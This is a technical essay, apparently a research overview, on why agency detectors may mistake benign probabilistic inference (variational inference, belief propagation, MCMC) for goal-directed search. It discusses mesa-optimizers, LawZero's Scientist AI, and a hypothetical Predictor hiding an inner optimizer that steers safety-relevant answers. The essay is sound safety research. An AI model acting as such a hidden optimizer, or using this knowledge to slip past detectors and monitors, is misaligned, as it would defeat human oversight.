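# Telling benign probabilistic inference from agency when validating agency detectors

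## Why a network that only infers can look like an agent

An agency detector is a test that people use to judge whether a trained neural network pursues goals. The test may be based on the network's behaviour, its internal workings, or how its outputs respond when someone changes the causes or effects of those outputs. Researchers want such tests because training can give a network goals that no designer specified and that may not show in its answers.

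A network that only infers what is probably true may do so by searching among candidate explanations and moving step by step towards those that score well. An agent searches in a similar way among candidate actions for one that achieves its goal. A detector that responds to the searching will therefore give a false positive on an inference network that has no goals, which makes such tests hard to trust. Few published studies have measured how often these false positives occur.

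### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A car will not start on a winter morning. Its owner can think of three causes, and from experience with this car she gives each a probability before she checks anything. These probabilities are the prior. She then switches on the headlights and finds them dim. For each cause, she estimates how probable dim headlights would be if that cause were the true one. These estimates are the likelihoods. She multiplies each cause's prior probability by its likelihood, then divides by the sum of these products so that the results add up to one. The results are the posterior, the probabilities of the causes given the dim headlights. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

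| Cause | Prior | Likelihood of dim headlights | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat battery | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.540 | 0.94 |
| Faulty starter motor | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.05 |
| Empty tank | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

In symbols, for a hypothesis h and evidence e, this is Bayes' rule:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) P(h) / Σ P(e | h′) P(h′)

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. The owner's wishes appear nowhere in it. A new battery may be the cheapest repair or the dearest, and the posterior stays at 94% either way.

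An inference network is a neural network trained to output probabilities of unobserved things given observations. For example, it might take a medical scan and return the probability of a tumour. When there are millions of hypotheses, or each hypothesis has many interdependent parts, scoring every hypothesis takes too long. Designers get around this in two ways. Amortized inference uses a trained network to map observations straight to an approximate posterior, instead of solving each case afresh. Iterative inference computes the posterior by repeated updates, as variational inference, message passing and Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) do, and these updates can look like the work of an agent.

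### An optimizer that wants nothing

Much of the discussion of hidden goals in neural networks starts from a definition that Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of candidates for those that "score high according to some objective function that is explicitly represented within the system". The candidates may be outputs, policies, plans, strategies "or similar". When training produces a network that is an optimizer in this sense, they call it a mesa-optimizer.

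The definition concerns the algorithm a system runs, so good results alone do not satisfy it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no algorithm; the optimizer was the person who chose its design from the possible ones. Image classifiers have low error because training optimized them for it, and Hubinger and colleagues do not generally count them as optimizers either. They do count TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning agent that plans by searching a tree of predicted future states.

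A network that diagnoses cars may have to choose among thousands of possible combinations of faults. It could start with one combination and score it by adding the logarithm of its prior to the logarithm of its likelihood. It could then repeatedly change one fault, keep the change if the score rises, and report the best combination it finds. This network would meet every clause of the 2019 definition, because it searches internally, the candidates are its possible outputs, and the network itself computes the score that ranks them.

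But the network's score for each hypothesis depends only on the prior and the evidence it already has. It does not depend on what the report causes, such as the owner buying a battery or missing her train. The network is searching over explanations, which means it scores hypotheses by how well they account for the evidence, given the prior. A search over outcomes scores possible outputs by their effects. A diagnostic network would be searching over outcomes if it ranked its possible reports by the repair bill each would lead to. The 2019 definition covers both networks equally.

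Hubinger and colleagues allowed for this gap. They were worried about systems that optimize for a coherent but unsafe objective, and in a footnote they say they assume that search gives a system enough structure to expect coherent objectives. They call this assumption reasonable but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such objectives. Anyone who uses the definition to detect goals makes the same assumption.

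The diagnostic network is imaginary, but researchers have found its like in trained models. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers (the architecture behind most large language models) to predict the next element of synthetic sequences. In the simplest task each element s followed from the one before through a fixed linear rule that the network could not see. The trained networks behaved as if they fitted a rule Φ to the sequence so far by gradient descent on the squared error

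L(Φ) = Σ ½ ‖s(t+1) − Φ s(t)‖²

and then applied the fitted rule to predict what came next. Networks with a single layer of simplified attention matched one step of gradient descent almost exactly. The error of full seven-layer transformers followed that of seven steps of a more elaborate version of the procedure.

This is inference in the strict sense, because for these sequences the Φ that minimizes squared error is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the hidden rule. Adding a penalty on large values of Φ makes it the most probable rule under a Gaussian prior. von Oswald and colleagues nonetheless call the mechanism a mesa-optimizer, citing the 2019 paper for the term. They use the term correctly, and the mechanism's objective is to fit a sequence that has already arrived.

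It is less clear how widely this holds. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) had already reported that pressure to predict correctly was enough to produce a learning algorithm inside a transformer's forward pass. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that training produces a transformer that performs one step of gradient descent on a least-squares problem when the data meet a certain condition, but that in general the trained transformer does not perform plain gradient descent on that problem. So some networks trained only to predict contain an optimizer of this kind, but we can't assume that any given one does.

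Engineers also build such optimizers into networks on purpose. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) trained language models of up to a billion parameters in which one type of layer contains a numerical solver. At every position in the text, the solver fits a linear map to the context so far. At run time it can iterate until the remaining error falls below a set tolerance, so some passages take more steps than others. Someone inspecting such a model would find an explicit objective, a loop that reduces it, and computation that increases with the difficulty of the problem, all of which is there to predict the next word slightly better. Knowing the solver's objective, which people wrote, does not settle what the rest of the network has learned from human text.

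### LawZero's Scientist AI

The problem has become practical because of a design for a powerful AI system that only makes inferences. The design is called Scientist AI and comes from LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit whose co-president and scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Scientist AI is meant to become highly capable at understanding the world without acquiring preferences about what happens in it.

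*The Scientist AI: Safe by Design, by Not Desiring* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026), a non-technical overview, breaks agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. It defines a system as goal-directed if the system prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess engine qualifies because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained in the standard way, on the log-likelihood of its data, has no such preference, but it would have one if its designer gave one class double weight.

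This definition classifies some networks differently from the 2019 one. The car-diagnosing network is an optimizer under the 2019 definition, but it has no preference about outcomes, so it doesn't qualify under this one. The double-weighted classifier does have a preference by this standard, though it may run no search and so may not count as an optimizer. A detector built on either definition will therefore make errors by the other's standard, and whoever validates it has to specify which property it should detect.

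The system has two learned parts. The March overview calls them an estimator and a generator, while the summer's formal paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), calls them the Predictor and the Explainer. The Predictor answers queries of the form "how probable is y, given x?". Its target is the posterior from conditioning a broad prior on a fixed dataset, in which "someone claimed X" and "X is true" are different statements. The Explainer proposes hypotheses that might bear on a query, such as a sketch of a proof when the query is whether a conjecture holds. Only the Predictor judges how probable these hypotheses are, and the system can average its answer over several sets of them.

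Any acting happens outside these parts, in code that LawZero calls a scaffold. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a scaffold that proposes deploying a software patch, while the Predictor forecasts the likely consequences of possible actions. The scaffold also contains a guardrail, which withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the probability of a specified harm too much. Training does not reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers, a property the designers call consequence-invariance.

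Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous Predictor is then very unlikely to emerge. By dangerous they mean one whose use, even behind the guardrail, would raise the odds of the harm above a set threshold. Their theorem bounds the probability that training yields one:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss before training starts, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. R is expected to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. For example, a chatbot guardrail might have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of 100 users to cause serious harm. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power −20,000.

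That figure should carry little weight here, and Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem does not assume independence. An inner optimizer would make the errors depend on one another, since a single mechanism in the weights could produce all 10,000. The "remaining concern", they write, is an inner optimizer in the Predictor's weights that gives generally coherent explanations while it steers the answers that matter for safety. They reply that it would have to be visible in the explanations, which people can audit, or else keep up a pattern of errors that is rare at every level of loss and that training does not reward. But they also say that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice, and that experiments can refute a claim that R is small but cannot certify it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, describes the result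 as a formal case that rests on assumptions and not "an absolute guarantee".

An agency detector could help fill this gap by examining the weights and outputs of the particular Predictor that training has produced. Detection would be hard because even an honest Predictor, working exactly as intended, uses its computation to find and weigh explanations. Some of those explanations describe scheming people or machines, because the world contains them.

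### Known positives, known negatives and the price of error

To tell whether a detector works, developers have to test it on networks where they already know the answer. A planted optimizer is a search over outcomes that someone has built or trained into a network for the detector to find. A benign control is a network known not to search over outcomes, so any alarm it sets off is false.

| | Detector raises an alarm | Detector stays silent |
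|---|---|---|
| Planted optimizer | Correct detection | False negative: a missed agent |
| Benign control | False positive: a false alarm | Correct pass |

The choice of controls can determine whether a detector passes validation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer tests a detector on 50 planted optimizers and 50 image classifiers that compute each answer in a single pass. It flags all of the optimizers and none of the classifiers. A detector that merely registers internal search would also get this perfect score, because the optimizers search and the classifiers do not. That same detector could raise 50 false alarms on 50 networks that perform iterative inference. To expose this fault, the controls have to search for explanations, and search about as hard as the planted optimizers do.

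A developer who believed a false alarm about an honest Predictor might abandon it for a system that does have goals but happened to pass, or might remove the step-by-step inference that made its answers accurate. Repeated false alarms do slower damage, because people who keep investigating alarms and finding nothing will stop investigating, and will then miss the real agents. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 networks are agents, and that a detector flags all 10 but also flags a tenth of the rest. It would raise 109 alarms, 99 of them false.

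A detector that misses an agent gives false assurance. This would be especially bad for the Scientist AI because LawZero proposes to use it as a monitor that blocks harmful actions by other AI systems. If a detector cleared a Predictor that contained an inner optimizer, the error would affect every system that Predictor monitors, and the clean result would give people a reason to stop looking.

A missed agent seems worse than a false alarm, but accepting any number of false alarms to catch every agent fails if inference itself triggers the detector. An honest Predictor and one that hides an inner optimizer both infer, so the detector flags both, and the developer still does not know which one she has.

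## What variational inference, message passing and MCMC optimize

Most known methods for finding and weighing explanations fall into three families. The families differ in which candidates the algorithm considers, how it scores them, how it updates, and when it stops. These differences help show what a detector might pick up from each family.

Most of what follows uses one example. The car's owner has narrowed the possible causes to a flat battery and a faulty starter motor, which she thinks are equally likely. She turns the key and hears rapid clicking. With invented numbers, the probability of clicking is 0.8 if the battery is flat and 0.2 if the starter is faulty. Multiplying each by the prior of 0.5 gives 0.4 and 0.1. Dividing each by their sum, 0.5, gives a posterior of 0.8 for the battery and 0.2 for the starter. Below, h stands for a hypothesis and x for the evidence.

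### Variational inference

Bayes' rule divides by p(x), the total probability of the evidence, which is a sum with one term for each hypothesis. In *Variational Inference*, Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016) work through a model that sorts n data points into K clusters, where the sum has Kⁿ terms. For 100 points and 10 clusters, that is 10¹⁰⁰ terms.

Variational inference avoids the sum by turning the problem into a search. The user picks a family of probability distributions that are easy to compute with, and the algorithm looks for the member closest to the posterior. Each candidate q is therefore a whole distribution over hypotheses. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise:

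KL(q ‖ posterior) = Σ q(h) log [ q(h) / p(h | x) ]

The algorithm can't compute this directly, because it contains the posterior. But the posterior equals p(x, h) / p(x), where p(x, h) is the prior times the likelihood. Substituting that in gives

KL(q ‖ posterior) = Σ q(h) log q(h) − Σ q(h) log p(x, h) + log p(x)

The first two terms need only q, the prior and the likelihood. With their signs reversed they make up the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

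ELBO(q) = Σ q(h) log p(x, h) − Σ q(h) log q(h)

Rearranging gives the identity on which the method rests:

log p(x) = ELBO(q) + KL(q ‖ posterior)

The left side does not depend on q, so an update that raises the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount. The algorithm can therefore approach the posterior without computing it. The divergence is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds log p(x), which is why it is called the evidence lower bound.

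The ELBO can also be written as the expected log-likelihood of the evidence under q, minus the divergence of q from the prior. It is high when q favours hypotheses that make the evidence probable and stays close to the prior, so increasing it is a search over explanations.

For the car, suppose the algorithm starts with q at 0.5 for each cause. The divergence from the posterior is then

0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.223

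in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Gradient ascent closes the gap by repeatedly moving q in the direction that raises the ELBO fastest. To keep the probabilities between 0 and 1, the algorithm can store q(battery) as 1/(1 + e^−θ) and update the number θ. The slope of the ELBO with respect to θ is q(1 − q)(ln 4 − θ), where q is short for q(battery) and ln 4 is the logarithm of 0.4/0.1. With a step size of 1, the first three updates give:

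| Updates so far | q(flat battery) | ELBO | KL to posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | −0.916 | 0.223 |
| 1 | 0.586 | −0.812 | 0.119 |
| 2 | 0.645 | −0.758 | 0.064 |
| 3 | 0.685 | −0.730 | 0.036 |

Apart from rounding, the last two columns add up to −0.693, the logarithm of 0.5. Further updates bring q as close to 0.8 as the user likes. In a real problem, the program would have only the ELBO column. Blei and colleagues say that users typically stop when the change in the ELBO falls below a small threshold.

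Coordinate ascent is the more traditional update. It splits the hypothesis into parts, gives each part its own distribution, and sets one of these at a time to its best value while holding the others fixed. For part j the best value is

q(h_j) ∝ exp{ E[ log p(x, h) ] }

where E averages over the current distributions of the other parts. The car problem has only one part, so there is nothing to average over and the formula returns the posterior in a single update. Gradient ascent needed many updates to climb the same score to the same answer. How long a network iterates therefore depends on its update rule as well as on what it is optimizing.

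Giving each part its own independent distribution is called the mean-field approximation. It reduces the computation needed for the search, but *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) warns that its estimates may be inaccurate when the parts are highly correlated. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that when the headlights are dim, the probability is 0.49 that only the battery is bad, 0.49 that only the alternator is bad, 0.01 that both are bad and 0.01 that neither is. Each part is then bad with probability 0.5. A mean-field algorithm that starts with the alternator at 0.4 will put the battery at 0.69, then the alternator at 0.19, the battery at 0.92 and the alternator at 0.04. It settles at about 0.98 for the battery and 0.02 for the alternator. If it had started with the alternator at 0.6, it would have settled at about 0.02 for the battery and 0.98 for the alternator.

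In this run, the network converges on one of two equally good explanations and assigns it increasing probability. This results from the starting point and from a family of distributions that cannot express "one or the other", though an observer could mistake it for a preference. The effect is also common in larger problems. Blei and colleagues ran coordinate ascent from 10 random starting points on an image clustering problem, and each run reached a different value of the ELBO.

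### Message passing

Message passing suits problems in which each part of a hypothesis interacts directly with only a few others. The best-known version is belief propagation (also called the sum-product algorithm). Yedidia, Freeman and Weiss (2004), in *Constructing Free Energy Approximations and Generalized Belief Propagation Algorithms*, note that researchers have many times invented the same or closely related algorithms, including the Kalman filter in signal processing and the decoders for some error-correcting codes.

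The user first writes the posterior as a product of factors, each of which involves only a few of the unknowns. In a diagram of the problem, each factor has a link to every unknown it involves. The algorithm then passes messages along the links, and a message is simply a list of numbers, one for each possible value of the unknown at one end. There are two updates:

n_{i→a}(h_i) = product of the messages m_{c→i}(h_i) from every factor c linked to i, except a

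m_{a→i}(h_i) = Σ f_a(h_a) × product of the messages n_{j→a}(h_j) from every unknown j linked to a, except i

In the second line, f_a is the factor, h_a stands for the values of all the unknowns it involves, and the sum runs over all of these except h_i. When the messages stop changing, the algorithm multiplies all the messages arriving at an unknown and rescales the product to add up to one. The result is called the belief for that unknown.

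A chain of two unknowns shows how it works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car's alternator is faulty with probability 0.2. The battery is flat with probability 0.9 if the alternator is faulty and 0.2 if it is sound. The headlights are dim with probability 0.9 if the battery is flat and 0.1 if it is charged. The owner sees that they are dim. The headlight factor sends the battery the message (0.9, 0.1), for flat and charged. The factor linking battery to alternator turns this into a message about the alternator:

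faulty: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

sound: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

Multiplying by the prior gives 0.164 and 0.208, so the alternator is faulty with probability 0.44, exactly as Bayes' rule gives. The algorithm is exact whenever the diagram is a tree, meaning that no path along the links leads back to its start. It is then an efficient way to organize a long sum, and no further improvement is possible once the messages have crossed the tree in both directions.

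Many real problems have loops. For example, the alternator might affect the radio both directly and through the battery. A message can then travel round the loop and return to its origin, where the algorithm counts it as new evidence. Engineers run the same updates anyway, often with surprisingly good results, but the updates sometimes fail badly. *Understanding the Behavior of Belief Propagation* (2022), a doctoral thesis, attributes the failures either to the updates having several fixed points, some more accurate than others, or to the fixed points being unstable, so that the messages never settle.

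Yedidia and colleagues explain the resting points with a quantity from physics. The ELBO with its sign reversed is what physicists call a variational free energy, an average energy minus an entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is). The Bethe free energy approximates it using only beliefs b_a about the small groups of unknowns that share a factor, and beliefs b_i about single unknowns:

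F = −Σ b_a ln f_a + Σ b_a ln b_a − Σ (d_i − 1) Σ b_i ln b_i

The first term is low when the beliefs give high probability to combinations with high factor values. The second is low when the beliefs are spread out. The third corrects for counting an unknown several times, once for each of the d_i factors linked to it. The approximation is exact when the graph is a tree.

They proved that the fixed points of belief propagation at which every belief is positive are exactly the interior stationary points of F, subject to the beliefs being consistent with one another. A stationary point is one where no small permitted change alters F to first order. They found the stationary points using Lagrange multipliers, which are extra variables that enforce constraints. These multipliers are the logarithms of the messages.

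So belief propagation has an objective, a free energy F, that does not appear in its two update rules. Yedidia and colleagues stress that an iteration need not reduce F, and that partway through a run the beliefs are typically inconsistent with one another. Other researchers have written algorithms that minimize F directly, which are somewhat slower but always converge.

Belief propagation's objective is not unique either. *Primal View on Belief Propagation* (2012) shows that the algorithm's fixed points are also stationary points of a different function, defined over different variables, all of whose stationary points are saddles. According to the paper, people previously understood belief propagation as a way of solving a set of "explicitly unrelated equations". Explaining where the algorithm settles by saying that it minimizes something is therefore a choice of one description out of at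 least two. The same difficulty arises when someone infers a hidden objective from the points where a trained network settles.

Loops can also make belief propagation favour one state when the true probabilities are equal. Yedidia and colleagues describe four unknowns with two states each, where every pair shares a factor that favours agreement. The factors treat the two states alike, so the true probability of each state is one half. A temperature T sets how strongly the unknowns are coupled. Above T = 2/ln 3, or about 1.8, belief propagation settles on a fixed point at one half. Below that temperature, this fixed point becomes unstable and two new ones appear, one for each state. The beliefs then all favour the same state, as in the mean-field example.

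### Markov chain Monte Carlo

MCMC holds one hypothesis at a time. It starts anywhere and proposes a change at random, then decides whether to accept it. In the Metropolis rule, with proposals that are equally likely in both directions, the probability of accepting a move from h to h′ is

min{ 1, p(h′ | x) / p(h | x) }

The algorithm always accepts a move to a more probable hypothesis. It accepts a move to a less probable one with probability equal to the ratio of the new hypothesis's posterior to the current one's. The unknown p(x) appears in both posteriors and cancels, so computing the ratio requires only the prior and the likelihood.

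In the car problem, suppose the sampler always proposes the other cause. From the starter it always moves to the battery, and from the battery it moves to the starter with probability 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. These rates balance when it spends 80% of its time on the battery, because 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 × 1. In the long run, it therefore visits each cause in proportion to its posterior probability.

The sampler keeps switching between hypotheses however long it runs, but the probability of finding it on each hypothesis converges. If it starts on the starter motor, the probability of finding it on the battery is 0 at first, then 1, 0.75 and 0.8125 after one, two and three steps. Over the same steps, the KL divergence of the sampler's distribution from the posterior falls from 1.609 nats to 0.223, 0.007 and 0.0005. This divergence can never rise from one step to the next when the posterior is the chain's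 stationary distribution. A detector that tracked the distribution over many runs would therefore register steady progress towards a target, even though a single run would look like a search that keeps abandoning its best candidate.

Langevin dynamics makes this progress precise for hypotheses made of continuous numbers, such as the battery's voltage. Each step follows the slope of the log-posterior uphill and then adds random noise:

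h ← h + ε ∇ log p(h | x) + √(2ε) z

Here ε is the step size and z is a fresh draw from a standard Gaussian. Without the last term, the update would be gradient ascent towards the most probable hypothesis.

In *Sampling as optimization in the space of measures*, Wibisono (2018) starts from a result he credits to Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto (1998). As the steps become infinitely small, the distribution of h follows the path of steepest descent on its KL divergence from the posterior. This path is a gradient flow in a space where each point is a distribution. Steepness depends on how distance between distributions is measured, and the result uses the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

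The divergence that the flow reduces has two parts:

KL(ρ ‖ posterior) = E_ρ[ −log p(h | x) ] − entropy(ρ)

where ρ is the current distribution of h and E_ρ is an average over it. Following the slope reduces the first part, and adding noise raises the entropy. Wibisono points out that the posterior is the only stationary point of this divergence, even if it has several peaks. The false resting points of the mean-field example can't arise here, because ρ is free to take any shape, though a sampler may need a very long time to cross from one peak to another.

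With a finite step size, the algorithm's final distribution differs slightly from its target. If the posterior is a Gaussian with variance 1 and the step size is 0.1, Wibisono's formula gives a final variance of about 1.05. Adding a Metropolis accept-or-reject decision to each step removes this bias but complicates the algorithm. A validator who compares such a network's output with the exact posterior should expect a small mismatch that has nothing to do with goals.

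The Metropolis and Langevin rules have no stopping condition, so the user decides how many samples to collect, usually after checking that the results have stopped drifting.

### Cooling turns a sampler into a maximizer

Suppose that someone changes one number in the sampler, so that its target is the fourth power of the posterior, rescaled to add up to one. The probability of the battery becomes

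0.8⁴ / (0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴) = 0.4096 / 0.4112 = 0.996

The Metropolis rule now accepts a proposed move from the battery to the starter with probability 0.25⁴, or 1 in 256, down from 1 in 4 before the change. Someone watching the sampler would probably conclude that it was climbing to the best hypothesis and staying there. With Langevin dynamics, the same change multiplies the uphill drift by four and leaves the noise unchanged.

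Physicists call this cooling, because raising probabilities to the power 1/T is equivalent to setting the temperature to T, which is one quarter here. Engineers who want the single best answer to a hard problem often use simulated annealing, which starts at a high temperature and lowers it gradually. As the temperature approaches zero, the sampler accepts almost no moves to less probable states and becomes a maximizer.

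The ELBO, the Bethe free energy and the divergence that Langevin dynamics reduces each combine a term that favours high-scoring hypotheses with an entropy term that favours spreading probability out. The optimum of the two terms together is the posterior, or the algorithm's approximation to it. Cooling weakens the entropy term, and without that term the optimal distribution puts all its probability on the highest-scoring hypothesis.

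A detector that flags the network at low temperature but not at high temperature is responding to how strongly the network maximizes. At both temperatures the sampler ranks hypotheses by the posterior, so it is searching over explanations.

### Reporting a posterior, sampling from it and picking its peak

Once a network has a posterior, it can output the whole distribution, "80% battery, 20% starter". It can also draw a sample, which gives "battery" 80% of the time and "starter" the rest, or pick the peak, which gives "battery" every time.

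These answers look very different from outside, yet the inference behind them can be identical. The network that samples gives contradictory answers to the same evidence, which an observer might take for evasiveness. The network that picks the peak gives the same firm answer even if the evidence weakens until the battery's probability drops to 51%, then switches abruptly when it falls below half. Blei and colleagues pick the peak as a routine last step in clustering. They fit a distribution over the possible clusters for each data point, then assign the point to the most likely one.

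Choosing the most probable explanation can also give an answer that seems perverse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car has one of three combinations of faults: a bad battery alone (probability 0.4), a bad alternator and starter (0.3), or a bad alternator and fuse (0.3). The battery alone is the most probable explanation, although the alternator is bad with probability 0.6. A network that outputs the most probable combination will therefore omit the alternator, while one that outputs a separate probability for each part will rank it first. Yedidia and colleagues treat these as two different objectives, served by slightly different algorithms. In belief propagation, replacing the sum in the message update with a maximum changes the objective from finding each part's probability to finding the most probable combination.

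Anyone validating an agency detector has to record both how a network computes its posterior and how it uses the result. Otherwise the detector may pass a network that reports probabilities but flag one that runs the same inference and then picks the most probable value.

### Direct and amortized optimization

All the algorithms so far are iterative, not amortized. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (2020) sets out the difference in terms of the numbers λ that describe the approximate posterior q. An iterative method optimizes λ separately for each observation x. An amortized method trains a function f with weights φ, so that

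λ = f(x; φ)

and training adjusts φ to make the ELBO high across a whole dataset. After that, each new case costs one pass through the network. The paper adds that a method of the first kind could in theory take a single step, as coordinate ascent did with the car, and that people call such methods iterative because in practice most of them are.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge extends the distinction to optimization in general. Direct optimization searches for the best answer to each problem as it arises. Examples are a chess program that searches a tree of moves before each turn, and variational inference run separately for each patient. Amortized optimization learns a mapping from problems to answers and then applies it, as a chess network does when it outputs a move without searching. Many strong systems combine the two, using a learned guess to start or guide the search.

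Millidge argues that direct and amortized optimizers have different safety properties. A direct optimizer with enough computing power can find answers unlike anything it has produced before. An amortized optimizer is limited by how well its learned mapping generalizes, so he expects its behaviour to stay closer to its training data. But he acknowledges that the best mapping for some problems may contain a direct optimizer. The sequence-predicting transformers of von Oswald and colleagues seem to be a mild case.

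The distinction between direct and amortized optimization concerns when a system optimizes, not what it scores. Variational inference and the chess program both optimize directly, but variational inference searches over explanations while the chess program searches over outcomes. A network trained to name winning moves is amortized, yet it may pursue victory more effectively than a weak search would. Whether a network optimizes directly therefore does not establish whether it has goals.

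Amortized inference is fast but somewhat inaccurate. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020), a paper on recurrence in vision, separates two sources of error. Some error arises because the family of distributions may not contain the posterior. The rest, called the amortization gap, arises because the network does not output the best member of the family for each case. The paper describes amortized and iterative inference as two ends of a continuum. Many designs lie in between, and most of those listed in *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) start with an amortized guess and refine it iteratively.

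Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, went further and trained a network to do the refining. The network receives the current λ and the slope of the ELBO at that point, and it outputs a new λ:

λ(t+1) = f( ∇ELBO(t), λ(t); φ )

The surrounding program computes the new slope and feeds it back in. Ordinary gradient ascent is the special case in which f adds a fixed multiple of the slope. Training finds f instead, so the network can learn when to take long or short steps. Marino and colleagues also show that, under certain assumptions, the usual one-pass network is the special case that stops after one step.

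In a second version, the network receives two sets of errors instead of the slope. One measures how far the current explanation is from reproducing the data, and the other measures how far it is from the prior. The ELBO trades off these two quantities, and the network learns to compute the update from them.

On images of handwritten digits, the learned updates reached better estimates than standard optimizers in fewer steps. Marino and colleagues trained the network with 16 iterations per image, and its estimates stayed stable when they ran it for hundreds. The gain over one-pass networks was small on the digits, where the error fell from 84.14 to 83.84 nats, and larger on news stories, where perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) fell from 323 to 285. The learned updates required more computation per case than a single pass.

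This design is hard for a detector to classify. The network repeatedly steps up an objective, adapts its step size to the objective's local shape, and stays near the maximum for far longer than it did in training. An investigator who examined only the weights would find a learned optimizer but not its objective, because the ELBO is in the surrounding program. Reading the whole program would show that the ELBO depends only on the evidence, the current estimate and the model of how hypotheses produce evidence.

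The table lists the four features for each family. For MCMC, it separates the single hypothesis the program stores from the distribution that improves as the program runs.

| | Candidates | Score | Update | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | Distributions q from a chosen family | The ELBO, which the program can compute | Set one part of q to its best value, or take a step up the slope | The ELBO has almost stopped rising, perhaps at a local optimum |
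| Message passing | Sets of messages and the beliefs they imply | None in the program; on graphs with loops, the fixed points are stationary points of the Bethe free energy | Recompute each message from its neighbours | The messages stop changing; with loops, they may never do so |
| MCMC | One hypothesis at a time; over many runs, a distribution of hypotheses | Posterior ratio (Metropolis) or slope of the log-posterior (Langevin); for the distribution, KL divergence from the posterior | Propose a change and accept or reject it, or step uphill and add noise | None in the rule; the user chooses the number of samples |

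## Which detector signals inference will trigger

Most proposed agency detectors look for one of five things: a search inside the network, representations of future moves, activations typical of networks with goals, a utility function that fits the network's behaviour, or an internal target that redirects the network when someone changes it. No study appears to report how often any of these detectors flags networks trained for probabilistic inference. Most of the predictions below therefore come from applying each detector's method to the car. The car's numbers are again invented.

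### Signs of search

The most direct way to apply the 2019 definition is to look inside a network for candidates, scores, and a step that uses the scores to improve the candidates. Building such a detector requires deciding what counts as a search, and known search methods differ a great deal. Monte Carlo tree search, which many game programs use, tries out sequences of moves and scores where they lead. Gradient descent holds a single candidate and adjusts it. Binary search starts with every candidate and discards half of them at each step. People often search for constraints before solutions, as when a chess player looks for threats she must answer before she considers any particular move.

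A definition that covered all of these would be something like "start with a set of options, use the input to turn it into a new set, and repeat until one remains". That is too broad to be useful, because most deep networks fit it. An image classifier, for example, takes in pictures full of noise and irrelevant detail and narrows them, layer by layer, to a distribution concentrated on one class. This does not seem to be the kind of optimization people worry about when they discuss mesa-optimizers.

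Measuring how much a network narrows the possibilities doesn't distinguish inference from agency either. Choosing one candidate from 2^N takes N bits of selection. If each of ten car parts may be faulty or sound, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. A diagnostic network that starts with all of them equally likely and ends with four equally likely has removed 8 bits of uncertainty. A route planner that starts with 1,024 routes and keeps the best four has also made 8 bits of selection.

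The separate steps of a search, such as generating, comparing or discarding options, are easier to define as detector signals, but inference contains them too. The Metropolis rule generates a proposal, compares it with the current hypothesis, and keeps one of the two. Variational inference repeatedly modifies a candidate to raise its score. Belief propagation is harder to classify, because it has no scored candidates and works more like a search through constraints. A detector would flag it if it required only repeated refinement, but not if it required a score.

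Refinement of predictions from layer to layer is weak evidence of agency. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, cite several studies suggesting that transformers and similar networks improve their predictions a little at each layer, whatever their task.

Researchers have observed one positive result of this kind on inference networks. Von Oswald and colleagues applied the 2019 definition to their sequence-predicting transformers, and the networks met it, although the researchers were not validating a detector.

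### Future moves and plans

A narrower test checks for representations of future moves. If a network chooses its next move by considering later ones, its activations should encode those later moves, and altering that encoding should change the choice.

Jenner and colleagues tested this on Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess engine. They used only its policy network, without the full engine's tree search. This network is a transformer that takes a board position and outputs a probability for every legal move in one pass. It processes each of the 64 squares much as a language model processes a word, so each square has its own activations.

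They started from 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning move. They discarded those that a weaker version of the network could solve and those that Leela got wrong, which left 22,500. For each one, they found a small change to the board that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then used activation patching, running Leela on the original board while overwriting one square's activations in one layer with those from the changed board.

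The solution to each puzzle begins with the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's second move. Overwriting the square where the second move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average in the tenth layer, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The square that differed between the boards and the square where the first move lands also had large effects, which is unsurprising. The largest effect among the other 61 squares averaged only 0.55.

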